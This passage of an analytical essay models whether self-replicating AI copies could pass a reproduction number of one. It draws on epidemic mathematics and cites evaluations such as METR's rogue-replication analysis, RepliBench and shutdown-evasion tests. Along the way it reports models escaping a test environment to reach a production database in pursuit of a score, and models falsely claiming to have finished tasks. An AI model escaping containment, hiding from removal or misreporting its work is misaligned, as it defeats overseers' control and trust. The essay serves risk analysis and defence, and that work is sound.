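Hardware sellers might refuse customers who cannot prove who they are. METR thought agents could probably get around basic identity checks through shell companies. Otherwise, they could buy ordinary gaming graphics cards, which by its estimate made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models. Most of those cards presumably belonged to people who were using them, so copies could have bought only a fraction of them.

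METR also asked specialists whether the authorities could shut down such a population. It concluded that the authorities could not easily do so, because agents that competently used known methods of staying anonymous could probably keep most of their computing clusters hidden.

The history of botnets supports METR up to a point, since police have rarely removed every copy of a botnet's malware. But an infected router costs its owner almost nothing, which is one reason Mozi survives. Someone who pays $50 to $100 a day for a data-centre chip is much more likely to notice that someone else is using it. Copies on expensive hardware may therefore not last as long as ordinary malware, at least if they use it without the owner's permission.

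The authorities also do not have to find every copy. If they raised the removal rate by 20 per cent, an R of 1.1 would fall to 0.92 and the population would die out, even if they never found most copies directly. An R of 2 would fall only to 1.67, and copies would still occupy 40 per cent of their niche, down from half. METR's pessimism about shutdown is most convincing when R is well above 1.

Rohlf, writing a month before METR, considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model at the time could break into well-protected systems that it could not study closely. That reason is now much weaker. Sistany recounts an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which two of its models escaped from a closed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then reached a production database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts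 AI models. Nobody had told them to attack anything, and they were only trying to get a better score on the test.

### Nuisance or catastrophe

A population that nobody can eliminate is not necessarily a disaster. Spam has survived every attempt to get rid of it, and most people barely notice it now. Some malware has become less harmful as it persisted. The versions of WannaCry that Mackenzie found still spreading had a broken encryption component, so they damaged no files. This probably helped them last, since their victims had no damage to report. Self-sustaining AI copies might likewise become a permanent source of small frauds and unwanted emails that costs money but threatens nobody's survival.

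Whether they do depends partly on how many there are and how much computing power they have. The 6,300 copies on household devices in the example above would together produce about as much text as two H100 chips. METR's fraudsters could afford thousands of more powerful chips. The model's abilities matter at least as much. Sistany reports that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser when directed to. A few thousand copies of such a model could do far more harm than as many copies of a model that can only write emails.

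A population of AI copies that begins as a nuisance could become more dangerous over time. Mozi is no more dangerous than it was a few years ago, because its program has not changed. An AI copy could become more capable without improving itself, by downloading a better open-weight model when one appeared. A population that had sent spam for three years could then gain new abilities within days, and it would already have machines, accounts and money. If internet providers did ignore Conficker because it seemed harmless, they might ignore such a population for the same reason until it had changed models.

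## How small gains in ability change the reproduction number

A model only slightly better than the last can raise R several-fold, because replication takes many steps and small gains at each step multiply. If a copy must fund itself, its ability to replicate also depends on the income left after running costs, and a few per cent more income can double that surplus.

### Ten steps in a row

To start another copy, an agent might have to find a machine, break into it, transfer the weights, install the software and so on. Suppose there are ten such steps, all of which must succeed, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of success. The whole attempt then succeeds 11 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁰). If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the whole attempt succeeds 35 per cent of the time.

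If nothing else changes, R rises in the same proportion. A population with an R of 0.5 at the lower reliability would have an R of 1.6 at the higher one, and R would pass one when each step worked about 86 per cent of the time. With n steps, making each step 1 per cent more reliable raises the overall success rate by about n per cent.

Real steps are unlikely to be equally hard. Suppose nine steps each work 95 per cent of the time and a tenth works only 5 per cent of the time. The whole attempt then succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. Perfecting the nine good steps would raise that to only 5 per cent, but raising the weak one to 50 per cent would raise it to 32 per cent. R might therefore barely change over several generations of better models, then rise tenfold when one of them improves enough at the weakest step.

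Small gains in reliability raise R by less if the agent can repeat a failed step without losing its progress. Suppose replication takes ten steps of an hour each, and time is what limits R. An agent that has to start again after any failure needs 42 hours on average for one success if its steps are 80 per cent reliable, and 19 hours if they are 90 per cent reliable, so R rises 2.2-fold. This is less than the rise from 11 to 35 per cent in the chance of completing all ten steps without a failure, because many failed attempts end early and take little time. An agent that can repeat just the failed step needs 12.5 hours in the first case and 11.1 in the second, so R rises by only 12.5 per cent.

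Allowing a limited number of retries moves the steep part of the curve to weaker models. If an agent has three tries at each step, improving each try from 80 to 90 per cent raises the chance of completing the whole task only from 92 to 99 per cent, but improving each try from 40 to 50 per cent raises it from 9 to 26 per cent.

Retries also help only if the agent detects that it has failed, the failure hasn't alerted anyone, and the next try has a real chance of going differently. A model that lacks a required skill may fail the same way a hundred times.

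### Thin margins

For copies that live on their earnings, R is proportional to w − c, the daily income minus the daily running cost. In the earlier example, a copy cost $24 a day to run and R reached one at an income of $28.17, which leaves $4.17 a day for new copies. One per cent more income is 28 cents, and 28 cents is 6.8 per cent of $4.17, so R rises by 6.8 per cent. In general, 1 per cent more income raises R by

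w / (w − c) per cent

A small rise in income has the largest proportional effect on R just above break-even. At an income of $25 a day, 1 per cent more raises R by 25 per cent, though only from 0.24 to 0.30. At $36 a day, it raises R by 3 per cent. Expensive hardware makes R more sensitive at the threshold of R = 1, because the margin there is still $4.17 a day and 1 per cent of a larger income is a larger share of it. For a copy at the threshold that pays $50 to $100 a day for an H200, 1 per cent more income raises R by 13 to 25 per cent.

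A better model might improve everything a little at once. Suppose R is at the threshold of 1, then income rises by 5 per cent, running costs fall by 5 per cent, the success rate of set-up attempts rises from 80 to 84 per cent, and copies last 31.5 days instead of the usual 30. R then rises to 1.8.

When margins are thin, R is just as sensitive to a fall in income. A 15 per cent fall would cut R from one to zero, so a price war among copies could undo the gains from a better model.

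The two effects compound when the paid work takes many steps. Suppose clients pay only for finished jobs, each job has ten steps, and a copy attempts jobs worth $100 a day. The other numbers are the same as before.

| Success at each step | Jobs finished | Daily income | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 22% | $22.13 | 0 |
| 87% | 25% | $24.84 | 0.20 |
| 88% | 28% | $27.85 | 0.92 |
| 89% | 31% | $31.18 | 1.72 |
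| 90% | 35% | $34.87 | 2.61 |

An increase of four percentage points takes the copy from losing money to producing more than two successors. If the copy checked its work and redid the bad parts, its reproduction number would change less sharply with ability, but it would have to pay for the checking.

### What tests of the steps have found

In the earliest tests, agents could do many of the steps but could not put them together. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues gave 12 tasks to four agents built on GPT-4 and an early Claude model. The agents often made plausible plans but completed only the easiest tasks. One task was to get a student's university password with a fraudulent email. (The student had agreed to take part, and the researchers intercepted the emails.) The agent took more than a hundred actions, but early on it researched a different person with the same name and then personalised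 the email for that person.

Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks with different kinds of obstacles because they did not want closely related scores that "would change abruptly when individual capabilities improved".

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University announced in the title of a paper that AI systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". In a larger study the following March, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems, most of them built on open-weight models that a researcher can run locally. They asked each system ten times to create a separate, running copy of itself, without telling it how. Eleven succeeded. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion weights to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion.

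A chain of ten equal steps would produce the same rise if the reliability of each step went from 79 to 96 per cent. That fits the multiplying effect but is weak evidence for it, because ten trials per system give only a rough success rate. Pan and colleagues also found that only models scoring above 39 on LiveBench, a test of general ability, could replicate. But a system that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing all ten trials, so some models below that score may also have been able to replicate occasionally.

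The setting was easy. The copies ran in containers, a light kind of virtual machine, on one physical server. By the study's definition, the agent had access to the target machine. It did not have to earn money, and the trial ended once the new copy answered requests. In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier experiments, including this one, for often not addressing whether copies persist and how they would pay for computing.

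OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on parts of the task and concluded that the models could do few of the most important parts. The models in the Fudan study rank well below those on public leaderboards, so the disagreement probably comes more from the tests and scaffolding than from the models. Pan and colleagues had their agents plan three steps ahead and write down what was still missing before each action. A figure such as 70 per cent therefore describes a model in a particular set-up and can't simply be put into a formula for R.

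The most detailed breakdown comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested models from early 2025 on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent in 15 families, and in nine on the hardest versions alone. But these scores count a task as passed if any of ten tries succeeds. If the tries are independent, a model that passes half the time with ten tries passes only about 7 per cent of the time with one. An escaped copy might well get ten tries at renting a server, but it may get only one at stealing weights before somebody notices.

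In its post introducing *RepliBench*, AISI attributed the models' inability to replicate to a few weak steps. The models were good at renting servers and sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at an identity check requiring a selfie and a matching forged ID, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running or to get weights past realistic defences. Progress at a single step could raise R the most when weaknesses are concentrated in this way. AISI expected the identity check to become much easier because better image generators had come out after the tests. It also saw a clear upward trend from older models to newer ones, though it does not claim that a model passing every part of the benchmark could replicate from start to finish.

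Retries cannot fix some of the failures in RepliBench. Models sometimes reported that they had completed a task when they had taken no action.

Raizada and colleagues tested eight models on five simpler tasks, such as copying their own code, scheduling a program to restart itself, and placing a copy in a neighbouring container. The models passed 26 of the 40 model-task combinations. The tasks did not include buying computing power or require any copy to make a copy of its own. GPT-5 passed two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed all five, a difference that is hard to explain by general ability. The test's overall mark, called an R-score, is unrelated to the reproduction number. It rewards speed and economy so heavily that a model that passed two tasks tied for first place with one that passed all five.

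*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, describes a harder test. Each of 21 model variants, dating from 2024 to mid-2025, had to keep an online service running while an automatic process kept shutting down its instances. The agent had to create a separate deployment that the process did not touch, because the process would also shut down any new instances started in the same place.

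Eighteen of the 21 models started new instances in at least some runs, and six did so in every run. But 14 never completed the escape. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed it in 70 per cent of runs. Newer models did not always do better, as the later Claude Sonnet 4 escaped in only 40 per cent. One Qwen model set the number of instances to nine and, when the number fell, set it to nine again. Its many retries didn't help because it never changed its approach.

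In the break-in experiments by Air and colleagues, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent within 12 months, according to Live Science. The gain seems to come from fixing a single weak step. The oldest model, Opus 4, already broke into the server every time, so almost all of the improvement must have been in what the models did after breaking in.

### A forecast for small models

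Small models matter because they can run in many more places. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman expected that by the end of the year, models with 30 billion weights or fewer would match GLM-5.2, the large model that spread across their simulated devices.

According to Nolan, the researchers tracked how quickly small, freely available models had improved and extended the trend. Extending a trend by less than three months is much safer than extending it by years. Replication is less certain to follow the general trend, because a small model could match GLM-5.2 in most respects and still fail at one step. But a model that fails often because every step is slightly unreliable needs only a little general progress to catch up.

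Even if the forecast is right, it does not imply an R above one, because GLM-5.2 spread only across unprotected devices. If a small model matched GLM-5.2, its success rate against devices in people's homes would still be unknown.

Some factors that determine R would also stay the same however clever the model became. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that a spreading model has to send large files between devices that don't normally communicate. Internet providers could look for these transfers and cut those devices off.

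The success rate can also rise without a better model. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

### A crossing in time

Since nobody has measured R, an example of how it might pass one has to assume a rate of progress. Suppose that R rises by 0.05 a month and copies last ten days on average. Starting and stopping happen at random at the current rates, so the population grows by (R − 1)/10 a day. Add up that growth over T months of 30 days, starting from the moment when R equals one, and the expected number of copies is multiplied by

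e^(0.075 T²)

| Months after R reaches one | R | Doubling time at that point | Copies for each one at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 139 days | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 46 days | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 23 days | 15 |
| 9 | 1.45 | 15 days | 435 |
| 12 | 1.60 | 12 days | 49,000 |

In the first month the population grows by 8 per cent, which would be hard to notice. It takes three months to double. By six months it has grown 15-fold and by twelve about 49,000-fold, if nothing limits it. In the twelfth month alone it grows more than fivefold, even though ability never jumps and R rises by the same 0.05 as in every other month. Growth accelerates because each month's growth rate is higher than the last and applies to a larger population.

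The resulting number of copies depends on how many are running when R reaches one. If there were one new start every day as R approached one, about 100 copies would be running when it got there. Those 100 would become about 1,500 after six months and almost five million after twelve, and new starts after that point would roughly double both figures.

The supply of devices would limit growth well before then. The two million household devices in the earlier example had room for about 133,000 groups, and at an R of 1.45 the population would level off at about 41,000 copies. The original 100 copies would reach that number in about nine months if nothing slowed them, but competition for devices would make it take longer.

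The averages also don't show how often chains die out. A chain that begins with one copy on the day R reaches one has about a 9 per cent chance of lasting, again ignoring limits. It can last only because R keeps rising while the chain is still small; if R stayed at exactly one, the chain would be certain to die out. With 100 copies running, it is very unlikely that all of their chains would die out.

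Six months after R passes one, defenders would have to prevent 23 per cent of new copies to bring it back to one. After twelve months they would have to prevent 38 per cent, which is harder but not hopeless. But the number of copies already running would have grown more than 3,000-fold over those six months, and they would take a long time to disappear if R was only just below one.

The time to reach each row of the table is proportional to the square root of the average lifetime, so if copies lasted two and a half days instead of ten, the population would reach each number in half the time. Stanciuc reports that replicators on household devices would probably need a day or more to make each copy, which rules out growth as fast as an ordinary worm's but still allows much faster growth than in this example. If ability improved more slowly, so that R rose by only 0.025 a month, the population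 would grow about fourfold in six months and 220-fold in twelve.

Abilities might not rise as smoothly as the example assumes, because companies release models on particular days. Suppose R has been 0.95 for a long time and a new start every two days keeps about 100 copies running. Then a better open-weight model comes out, the copies switch to it, and R jumps to 1.6 overnight. The population now doubles in 12 days instead of three months. It grows 15-fold in 45 days and 49,000-fold in six months, half the time it took when R rose gradually to the same value. Defenders lose the early months of slow growth, when they might have noticed a slight increase and had time to react.

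The release could be modest. If replication takes ten equally reliable steps, raising the reliability of each from 80 to just over 84 per cent would raise R from 0.95 to 1.6. Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* describes a similar effect in ordinary use. GLM-5.2 looked like a minor update to GLM-5.1, but a small improvement on benchmarks made it useful for many new purposes.

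A new model might not raise R that abruptly in practice. The copies would have to fit it on the hardware they already occupied, and defenders could use it from the same day to find them. If it helped defenders more than the copies, R could fall. But organisations that take weeks to install a patch may also take weeks to put a new model to work. A six-week delay at an R of 1.6 would let 100 copies grow to more than 1,200.

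## When copies help one another or improve

The simple epidemic model leaves out the possibility that AI copies could help one another, so that R rises with their number, or improve from one generation to the next. Cooperation can make a population jump from almost nothing to a large size at the threshold, and then keep it large even if conditions get much worse. Improvement can rescue a chain of copies that would otherwise die out.

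### Strength in numbers

In the models so far, each extra copy made things slightly harder for the others by taking up a machine or a customer. In some species, each extra individual instead helps the others while numbers are low. In the 1930s, the ecologist Warder Clyde Allee showed that goldfish survived better in tanks that held more of them, and ecologists now use the term Allee effect for cases where individuals do better in a larger population. In some epidemic models, a similar feature called a backward bifurcation lets a widespread disease persist even though its basic reproduction number is below one.

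Shared money could have this effect. The copy in the earlier example costs $24 a day to run, needs $100 for each attempt to set up a successor and loses its savings when it stops. If it earns $29 a day, its R is 0.84. If many such copies share a wallet that outlasts any one of them, no savings are lost when a copy stops, and R is 1.2. Five copies would get most of the benefit, since together they would save $100 every four days and would lose the wallet only if all five stopped. But anyone who seized the wallet would take all the copies' savings at once.

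Copies could also become too numerous for defenders to control. Suppose each copy starts a new one every ten days on average, and each day defenders can remove 20 per cent of copies, up to 20 copies. With fewer than 100 copies running, R is 0.5. With 200, the defenders can remove only 10 per cent a day, so R is one, and with 400 it is two. The population dies out if it starts below 200 and grows if it starts above. Doubling the defenders' limit to 40 copies a day would raise that threshold to 400.

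Some defenders are more likely to be overwhelmed than others. A single hosting company's complaints team, or a police unit, can easily have more cases than it can handle. But when copies occupy machines in a thousand companies, each owner has a reason to look for them, so the capacity to remove copies grows with the number of victims.

### A population with two possible fates

Suppose that in a population of N copies, the daily growth per copy is

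−0.02 + 0.0004N − 0.0000004N²

The first term is the growth rate of a lone copy. If it starts new copies at a rate of 20 per cent a day and the removal rate is 22 per cent a day, its R is 0.91. The second term is the help that copies give one another. The third is competition, which matters only once there are many copies.

A population of 10 copies shrinks by 1.6 per cent a day, while one of 100 grows by 1.6 per cent a day. Growth peaks at 8 per cent a day with 500 copies, when R is 1.36. At 1,000, the copies crowd one another so much that the population shrinks again. Growth is zero at about 53 copies and at about 947. A population below 53 dies out, and one between 53 and 947 grows until it reaches 947.

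If copies start and stop at random at these rates, a single copy and its descendants therefore have only about one chance in 660 of getting past the danger zone. A steady stream of new starts can sustain a population. Without cooperation, one new start every four days would keep about a dozen copies running indefinitely. If copies cooperate, the same rate is just about enough to carry the population past 53, after which it no longer needs new starts. This assumes that copies from different starts cooperate, as they might if they all ran the same published program.

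Suppose better models gradually raise the rate at which a lone copy starts new ones from 20 to 22 per cent a day. The first term then rises to zero, and even the smallest population can grow.

| First term (daily growth of a lone copy) | Population dies out below | Large population settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no lower limit | 1,000 |
| −0.02 | 53 | 947 |
| −0.05 | 146 | 854 |
| −0.08 | 276 | 724 |
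| −0.10 | 500 | 500 |
| below −0.10 | always | – |

As long as the first term is slightly negative, a population that starts with a few copies stays near zero. Once the term reaches zero, the population grows to about 1,000. The transition is discontinuous because no size in between is stable. Without cooperation, a population whose R had just passed one would settle at a tiny fraction of its niche and grow from there as R rose.

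The jump is in the population's final size, which can take a long time to reach. With the first term at zero, a population of ten copies that doesn't die out by chance takes about 230 days to reach 100, then only 33 more days to reach 900. The growth rate rises with the population until there are 500 copies, whereas in an ordinary epidemic it falls as the epidemic gets larger.

### Why the jump is hard to reverse

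Defenders could have prevented the jump by keeping the removal rate just above 22 per cent a day, but that rate is far too low to reverse it. Even at 27 per cent a day, which makes the first term −0.05, the population falls only from 1,000 to 854. Defenders have to remove 32 per cent of copies a day, which lowers the first term to −0.10 and cuts the copies' average lifetime from four and a half days to about three. The population shrinks to 500 as the removal rate rises to that level, then collapses.

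Defenders who gave up at 30 per cent would have worked hard to reduce the population by about a quarter, without knowing that they were close to eliminating it.

In the ordinary model, a raid that leaves R above one only delays growth, but in a population that depends on cooperation, it can wipe the population out. If the removal rate is 27 per cent a day, a raid that removes 83 per cent of the 854 copies leaves fewer than 146. These are too few to sustain themselves, so they die out without further raids. Combining steady removal with a raid works better than either measure alone.

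The more copies can help one another in total, the harder the reversal is. In the example, cooperation raises R by up to 45 per cent for copies that, alone, would just replace themselves, so defenders have to lower a lone copy's R to 0.69 to end the population. If cooperation could add at most 10 per cent, lowering it to about 0.91 would be enough.

However, very little help between copies is enough to cause a jump of some size. A jump occurs whenever, at low numbers, each extra copy benefits the others more than it crowds them. In a niche with room for 133,000 copies, such as the household devices in the earlier example, one more copy lowers everyone's R by less than 0.001 per cent, so almost any benefit from sharing would outweigh the crowding.

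### Evidence that copies help one another

Guan and colleagues designed their worm's copies to cooperate. The copies shared what they found, reserved targets so that no two attacked the same machine, and shared the computing power that ran the model. Copies elsewhere could retake a machine after its owner had cleaned it, although nobody tried to clean one during the experiment. The researchers attribute the worm's persistence to this cooperation, since most individual attempts to take over a machine failed.

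It is unclear whether R rose with the number of copies. A rising R would have made growth faster than exponential, and the worm's growth was linear at best. But crowding on such a small network could easily have hidden a benefit from sharing. Running the worm with sharing switched off, or on a larger network in separate runs starting with one, ten and fifty copies, would settle the question.

A larger population could also hurt the copies. Ten copies might go unnoticed for months, whereas ten thousand would make the news, and companies that had ignored the problem would start looking for them. If attention grows faster than the benefits of sharing, R falls as the population grows and there is no jump.

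### Improving before the chain dies out

A chain with an R below one always ends if every copy is the same. In 2003, the biologist Rustom Antia and colleagues showed that an infection can avoid dying out if it changes as it spreads. A virus that has just passed from animals to humans may spread poorly, but each patient gives it another chance to mutate. If a mutation raises R above one before the chain ends, an epidemic becomes possible. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* simulates this as a series of introductions from animals that continues until an adapted pathogen emerges.

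Suppose each new AI copy has a 1 per cent chance of a change that raises its R to 2, and that it passes the change on to its successors. At an R of 0.9, a chain contains an average of nine copies besides the first, so the chance of a change is roughly 9 per cent. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, about 80 per cent of changed copies start a lasting line. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 7 per cent that a chain starts a lasting line. The true figure is 5.3 per cent, because a few long chains contain most of the copies, and some of those chains would produce several changed copies when one is enough.

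| R without the change | Chance of lasting survival, no change possible | Chance with a 1% chance of change per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 10% |
| 1.01 | 2% | 12% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 22% |

With constant rates of copying and removal, the first two figures in the last column would be 0.5 and 3.2 per cent.

The threshold at R = 1 has almost disappeared from the last column. Cooperation makes the change at that threshold more abrupt, while adaptation makes it more gradual. Adaptation also makes an R below one less reassuring. Without it, a million starts at an R of 0.9 would all eventually die out. With it, 13 starts at that R are enough for an even chance of a lasting population, and about 90 are enough at an R of 0.5.

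*The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) treats each variant as a separate type, much like the two kinds of host in the next-generation matrix. An outbreak has some chance of lasting if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above one. In the example that eigenvalue is 2, however rare the change is. Even an accurate measurement of 0.9 among the copies now running would therefore give no information about the variant that could sustain an outbreak.

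A population can look as if it is dying out while this happens. Suppose 99 copies have an R of 0.9 and one has an R of 1.2. The better copy's line has about a 31 per cent chance of surviving. If it does survive and grows at its average rate, the total falls to about 35 after 14 generations, then recovers to 100 after 25. *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* describes a more extreme case in a simulated disease with an R of only 0.25. Infections fell almost to zero before variants more than four times as fit took over and the disease returned. The pathogen in that run mutated a hundred times as fast as the one in the study's ordinary pandemic scenario, so the result shows that such a recovery is possible but gives little indication of how often to expect one.

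Evidence from biological viruses is mixed. The oral polio vaccine contains a live virus designed to have an R below one, but according to *A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution*, it can still evolve to spread better. *Mitigating Future Respiratory Virus Pandemics* points out that most viruses have an R below one when they first reach humans, and that a great many fail before one becomes highly transmissible, which it calls extremely rare.

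Escape is much rarer when it requires several changes in a row. *Insights into the Evolution and Emergence of a Novel Infectious Disease* models a pathogen with three strains, of which only the third can sustain itself. If AI copies had to go from an R of 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 2, with a 1 per cent chance of each step, about one start in 1,900 would escape. If the first change left R at 0.5, about one in 13,000 would. An early change that raises R therefore makes escape more likely, even if R stays below one.

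How soon a lasting variant appears depends on the chance that a new copy acquires a useful change, which nobody knows for AI copies. In the earlier example, with an R of 0.95 and a new start each day, 200 copies were running and copying added about 19 more a day. If one new copy in a hundred acquired a change that raised its R to 2, a lasting variant would appear within about a week on average. If one in ten thousand did, it would take almost two years, which is still short compared with how long botnets last.

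### What can change when the weights stay the same

Copies with identical weights cannot evolve through their weights, as Hintze observed. But running copies can still differ in their instructions, notes, tools and scaffolding.

The best evidence that such differences matter comes from Nolan, who reported that set-up success rose from 45 to as much as 84 per cent when small models left notes for later copies, without any change to the models' weights.

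If nothing else limits replication, R rises in proportion to set-up success, by a factor of almost 1.9. A chain with an R of 0.6 in its first generation could reach 1.12 if it survived long enough. If R were 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in the first three generations and 1.12 from then on, about 8 per cent of starts would lead to a lasting population, compared with none if the copies had no notes.

A model writes a note because something worked or failed, and every later copy that reads the note can benefit. A mutation, by contrast, is random, usually does nothing or does harm, and can benefit only the descendants of the individual that has it. A chain of copies that passes on notes may therefore need only enough generations to learn what its surroundings require, rather than a one-in-a-hundred stroke of luck.

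The 84 per cent is the best result among the later generations, though, and it covers only one step of several. Notes on setting up a model on one kind of device may also be useless on another, and they don't make a copy last longer.

Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls, although they had not instructed it to improve that code. Each new copy also received its parent's information about which targets remained. The experiment did not measure whether the rewritten versions produced more successors than the original.

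*Personality self-replicators*, a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, considers agents defined almost entirely by their files. OpenClaw is an open-source program that lets a language model act over long periods, and about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. To replicate, an agent copies that text to another server and starts OpenClaw there, using a model hosted by a company. The upload takes about a second because the agent doesn't have to copy the model's weights, which could fill a terabyte for a large model.

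The post treats edits to these files as mutations. Agents whose files make them better at spreading, or more inclined to try, leave more successors, so both traits should become more common over time. Two agents can also merge their files. Most edits don't stop an agent from working. The underlying model still limits how much an agent can improve, since no instructions can make it much cleverer than the model it calls.

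That dependence is also the main weakness of such agents, because the company that hosts the model can cut them off. The post therefore describes them as less dangerous than models that copy their own weights, and compares them to computer viruses. According to the post, they should be much easier to stop before they spread and begin to evolve. When the post appeared, only the most sophisticated models could run an agent for long, which gave a few companies a lot of control. Capable open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 have since weakened that control.

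The danger from evolution in AI would depend partly on what determines which systems reproduce. *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people choose which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines this. A response in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), draws a similar distinction between domestication and blind evolution. It argues that selection does not by itself make AI selfish or dangerous.

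That is reassuring about AI products, because companies choose which versions to develop further, as farmers choose which cattle to breed. It is less reassuring about copies outside human control, because nobody chooses which ones reproduce. Defenders do influence which copies survive, but mostly by removing those they notice, which favours copies that are hard to notice. Such copies might be less harmful, like the versions of WannaCry that lasted because they no longer damaged files, or they might be better at hiding.

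### Too many mistakes

Change can also ruin a copy. If copying introduces errors too often, natural selection cannot preserve the fittest version, because errors destroy it faster than it multiplies. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, called the error threshold, in 1971.

Eigen was concerned with the loss of the fittest version, which need not end the whole population. *Viral Evolution and Adaptation as a Multivariate Branching Process* (2011) gives a related condition for extinction. If d is the chance that a new copy has a harmful change, the population can last only if

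R(1 − d) > 1

where R is the number of offspring that the fittest type leaves. With an R of 2, harmful changes can affect up to half of all new copies. With an R of 1.05, the limit is about 5 per cent. It is the same formula as for the share of new copies that defenders have to prevent, since a broken successor is as good as a prevented one.

Hintze asked a tiny model to write out its successor's program, and it made a fatal error 28 per cent of the time. To sustain itself, it would have needed an R of at least 1.4, counting the failed copies. Longer texts are more likely to contain a fatal error when copied. If a copy rewrites ten lines of its instructions and each line has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake, 90 per cent of its successors work and R has to be above 1.1. If it rewrites a hundred lines, only 37 per cent work and R has to be above 2.7.

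AI copies have ways around this limit that viruses lack. They can copy a file exactly, change only a small part of it, keep the previous version, and test a change before passing it on. The error threshold is therefore a serious obstacle only to copies that rewrite themselves extensively and check the results badly. The false reports of success in RepliBench suggest that some models check their results badly.

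Copies can also die out if they change too little. *A stochastic model for immune response with mutations and evolution* (Grejo, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) describes a pathogen whose mutations either help it escape the immune system for a while or make it sterile. For some settings of the model, the pathogen can survive only if mutations are neither too rare nor too common. Similarly, a single patch could stop every AI copy if they were all identical, but if the copies varied too much, most would be broken.

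Sharing makes improvements more valuable, but it also makes mistakes more dangerous. In the example with two possible fates, a population of 947 copies could survive almost anything that affected only a few of them. But if all of them adopted a mistaken note that cut their daily rate of copying by ten percentage points, the first term would fall from −0.02 to −0.12 and the population would die out. Defenders who could plant such a note would not need to find each copy.

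## Whether crossing one is a genuine phase transition

Crossing R = 1 is a phase transition in the sense physicists use. In the basic model it is a mild one, because the chance of a lasting population starts rising at the threshold but does not jump. Whether anyone would experience the crossing as sudden is a separate question that depends on which change is meant.

### What a phase transition is

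A phase transition is an abrupt change in the state of a large system as some condition passes a critical value. Physicists describe it with a control variable, which is the condition that changes, and an outcome, or "order parameter," which describes the system's state.

When water freezes, temperature is the control variable and density can serve as the outcome. Freezing is a discontinuous transition because the density jumps at 0 °C. An iron magnet's magnetism weakens as the iron heats up, reaches zero at about 770 °C and stays there. This is a continuous transition because the magnetism doesn't jump, although a graph of it against temperature has a sharp corner at 770 °C.

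For AI copies, R is the control variable. The outcome can be either the chance that a single initial copy leads to a lasting population or the share of its niche that the population eventually occupies. If copying and removal rates are constant and machines become available again after copies are removed, both outcomes are zero up to R = 1 and 1 − 1/R above it. The graph therefore has a corner at R = 1, like the magnet's. If copies help one another enough, the population's eventual size jumps, as the density of water does when it freezes.

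The comparison with physics has a mathematical basis. *Critical scaling of stochastic epidemic models* (Lalley, 2007) describes an epidemic as a random network. Suppose each machine can host a copy only once. For each pair of machines, a separate coin toss decides whether a copy on one would take over the other, and a line joins the two if it would. A chain eventually reaches every machine connected to the first by a path of lines. If machines have fewer than one line each on average, all connected groups are tiny. If they have more than one, a single group contains a sizeable share of the machines. Mathematicians regard the appearance of this giant group as a standard example of a phase transition.

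The corner exists only in an infinitely large system observed for an unlimited time. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 monograph on the theory of deep learning, applies the same idea to AI abilities by looking for smooth curves that approach a sharp one as the system grows. A real magnet is also finite, but it contains so many atoms that nobody could detect the rounding of the corner. A niche for AI copies may be small enough for the rounding to matter.

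### The argument that sudden abilities are a mirage

The best-known doubts about sudden change in AI concern abilities. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On some tasks, such as arithmetic, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, then suddenly did well.

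*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose the answer to an addition problem has five digits, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent, the average number of correct digits rises steadily from 2.5 to 3.5 to 4.5, while the share of perfect answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Counting only perfect answers can therefore make steady improvement look like a sudden jump.

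"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-3 models added pairs of four-digit numbers. When only perfect answers got credit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When the same answers were scored by how many corrections each needed, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models gave perfect answers more often than chance would explain, which earlier tests had been too short to detect.

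The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or none. The researchers also created an emergent ability on purpose. They trained networks to reconstruct images, and larger networks did gradually better. The improvement looked sudden when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff.

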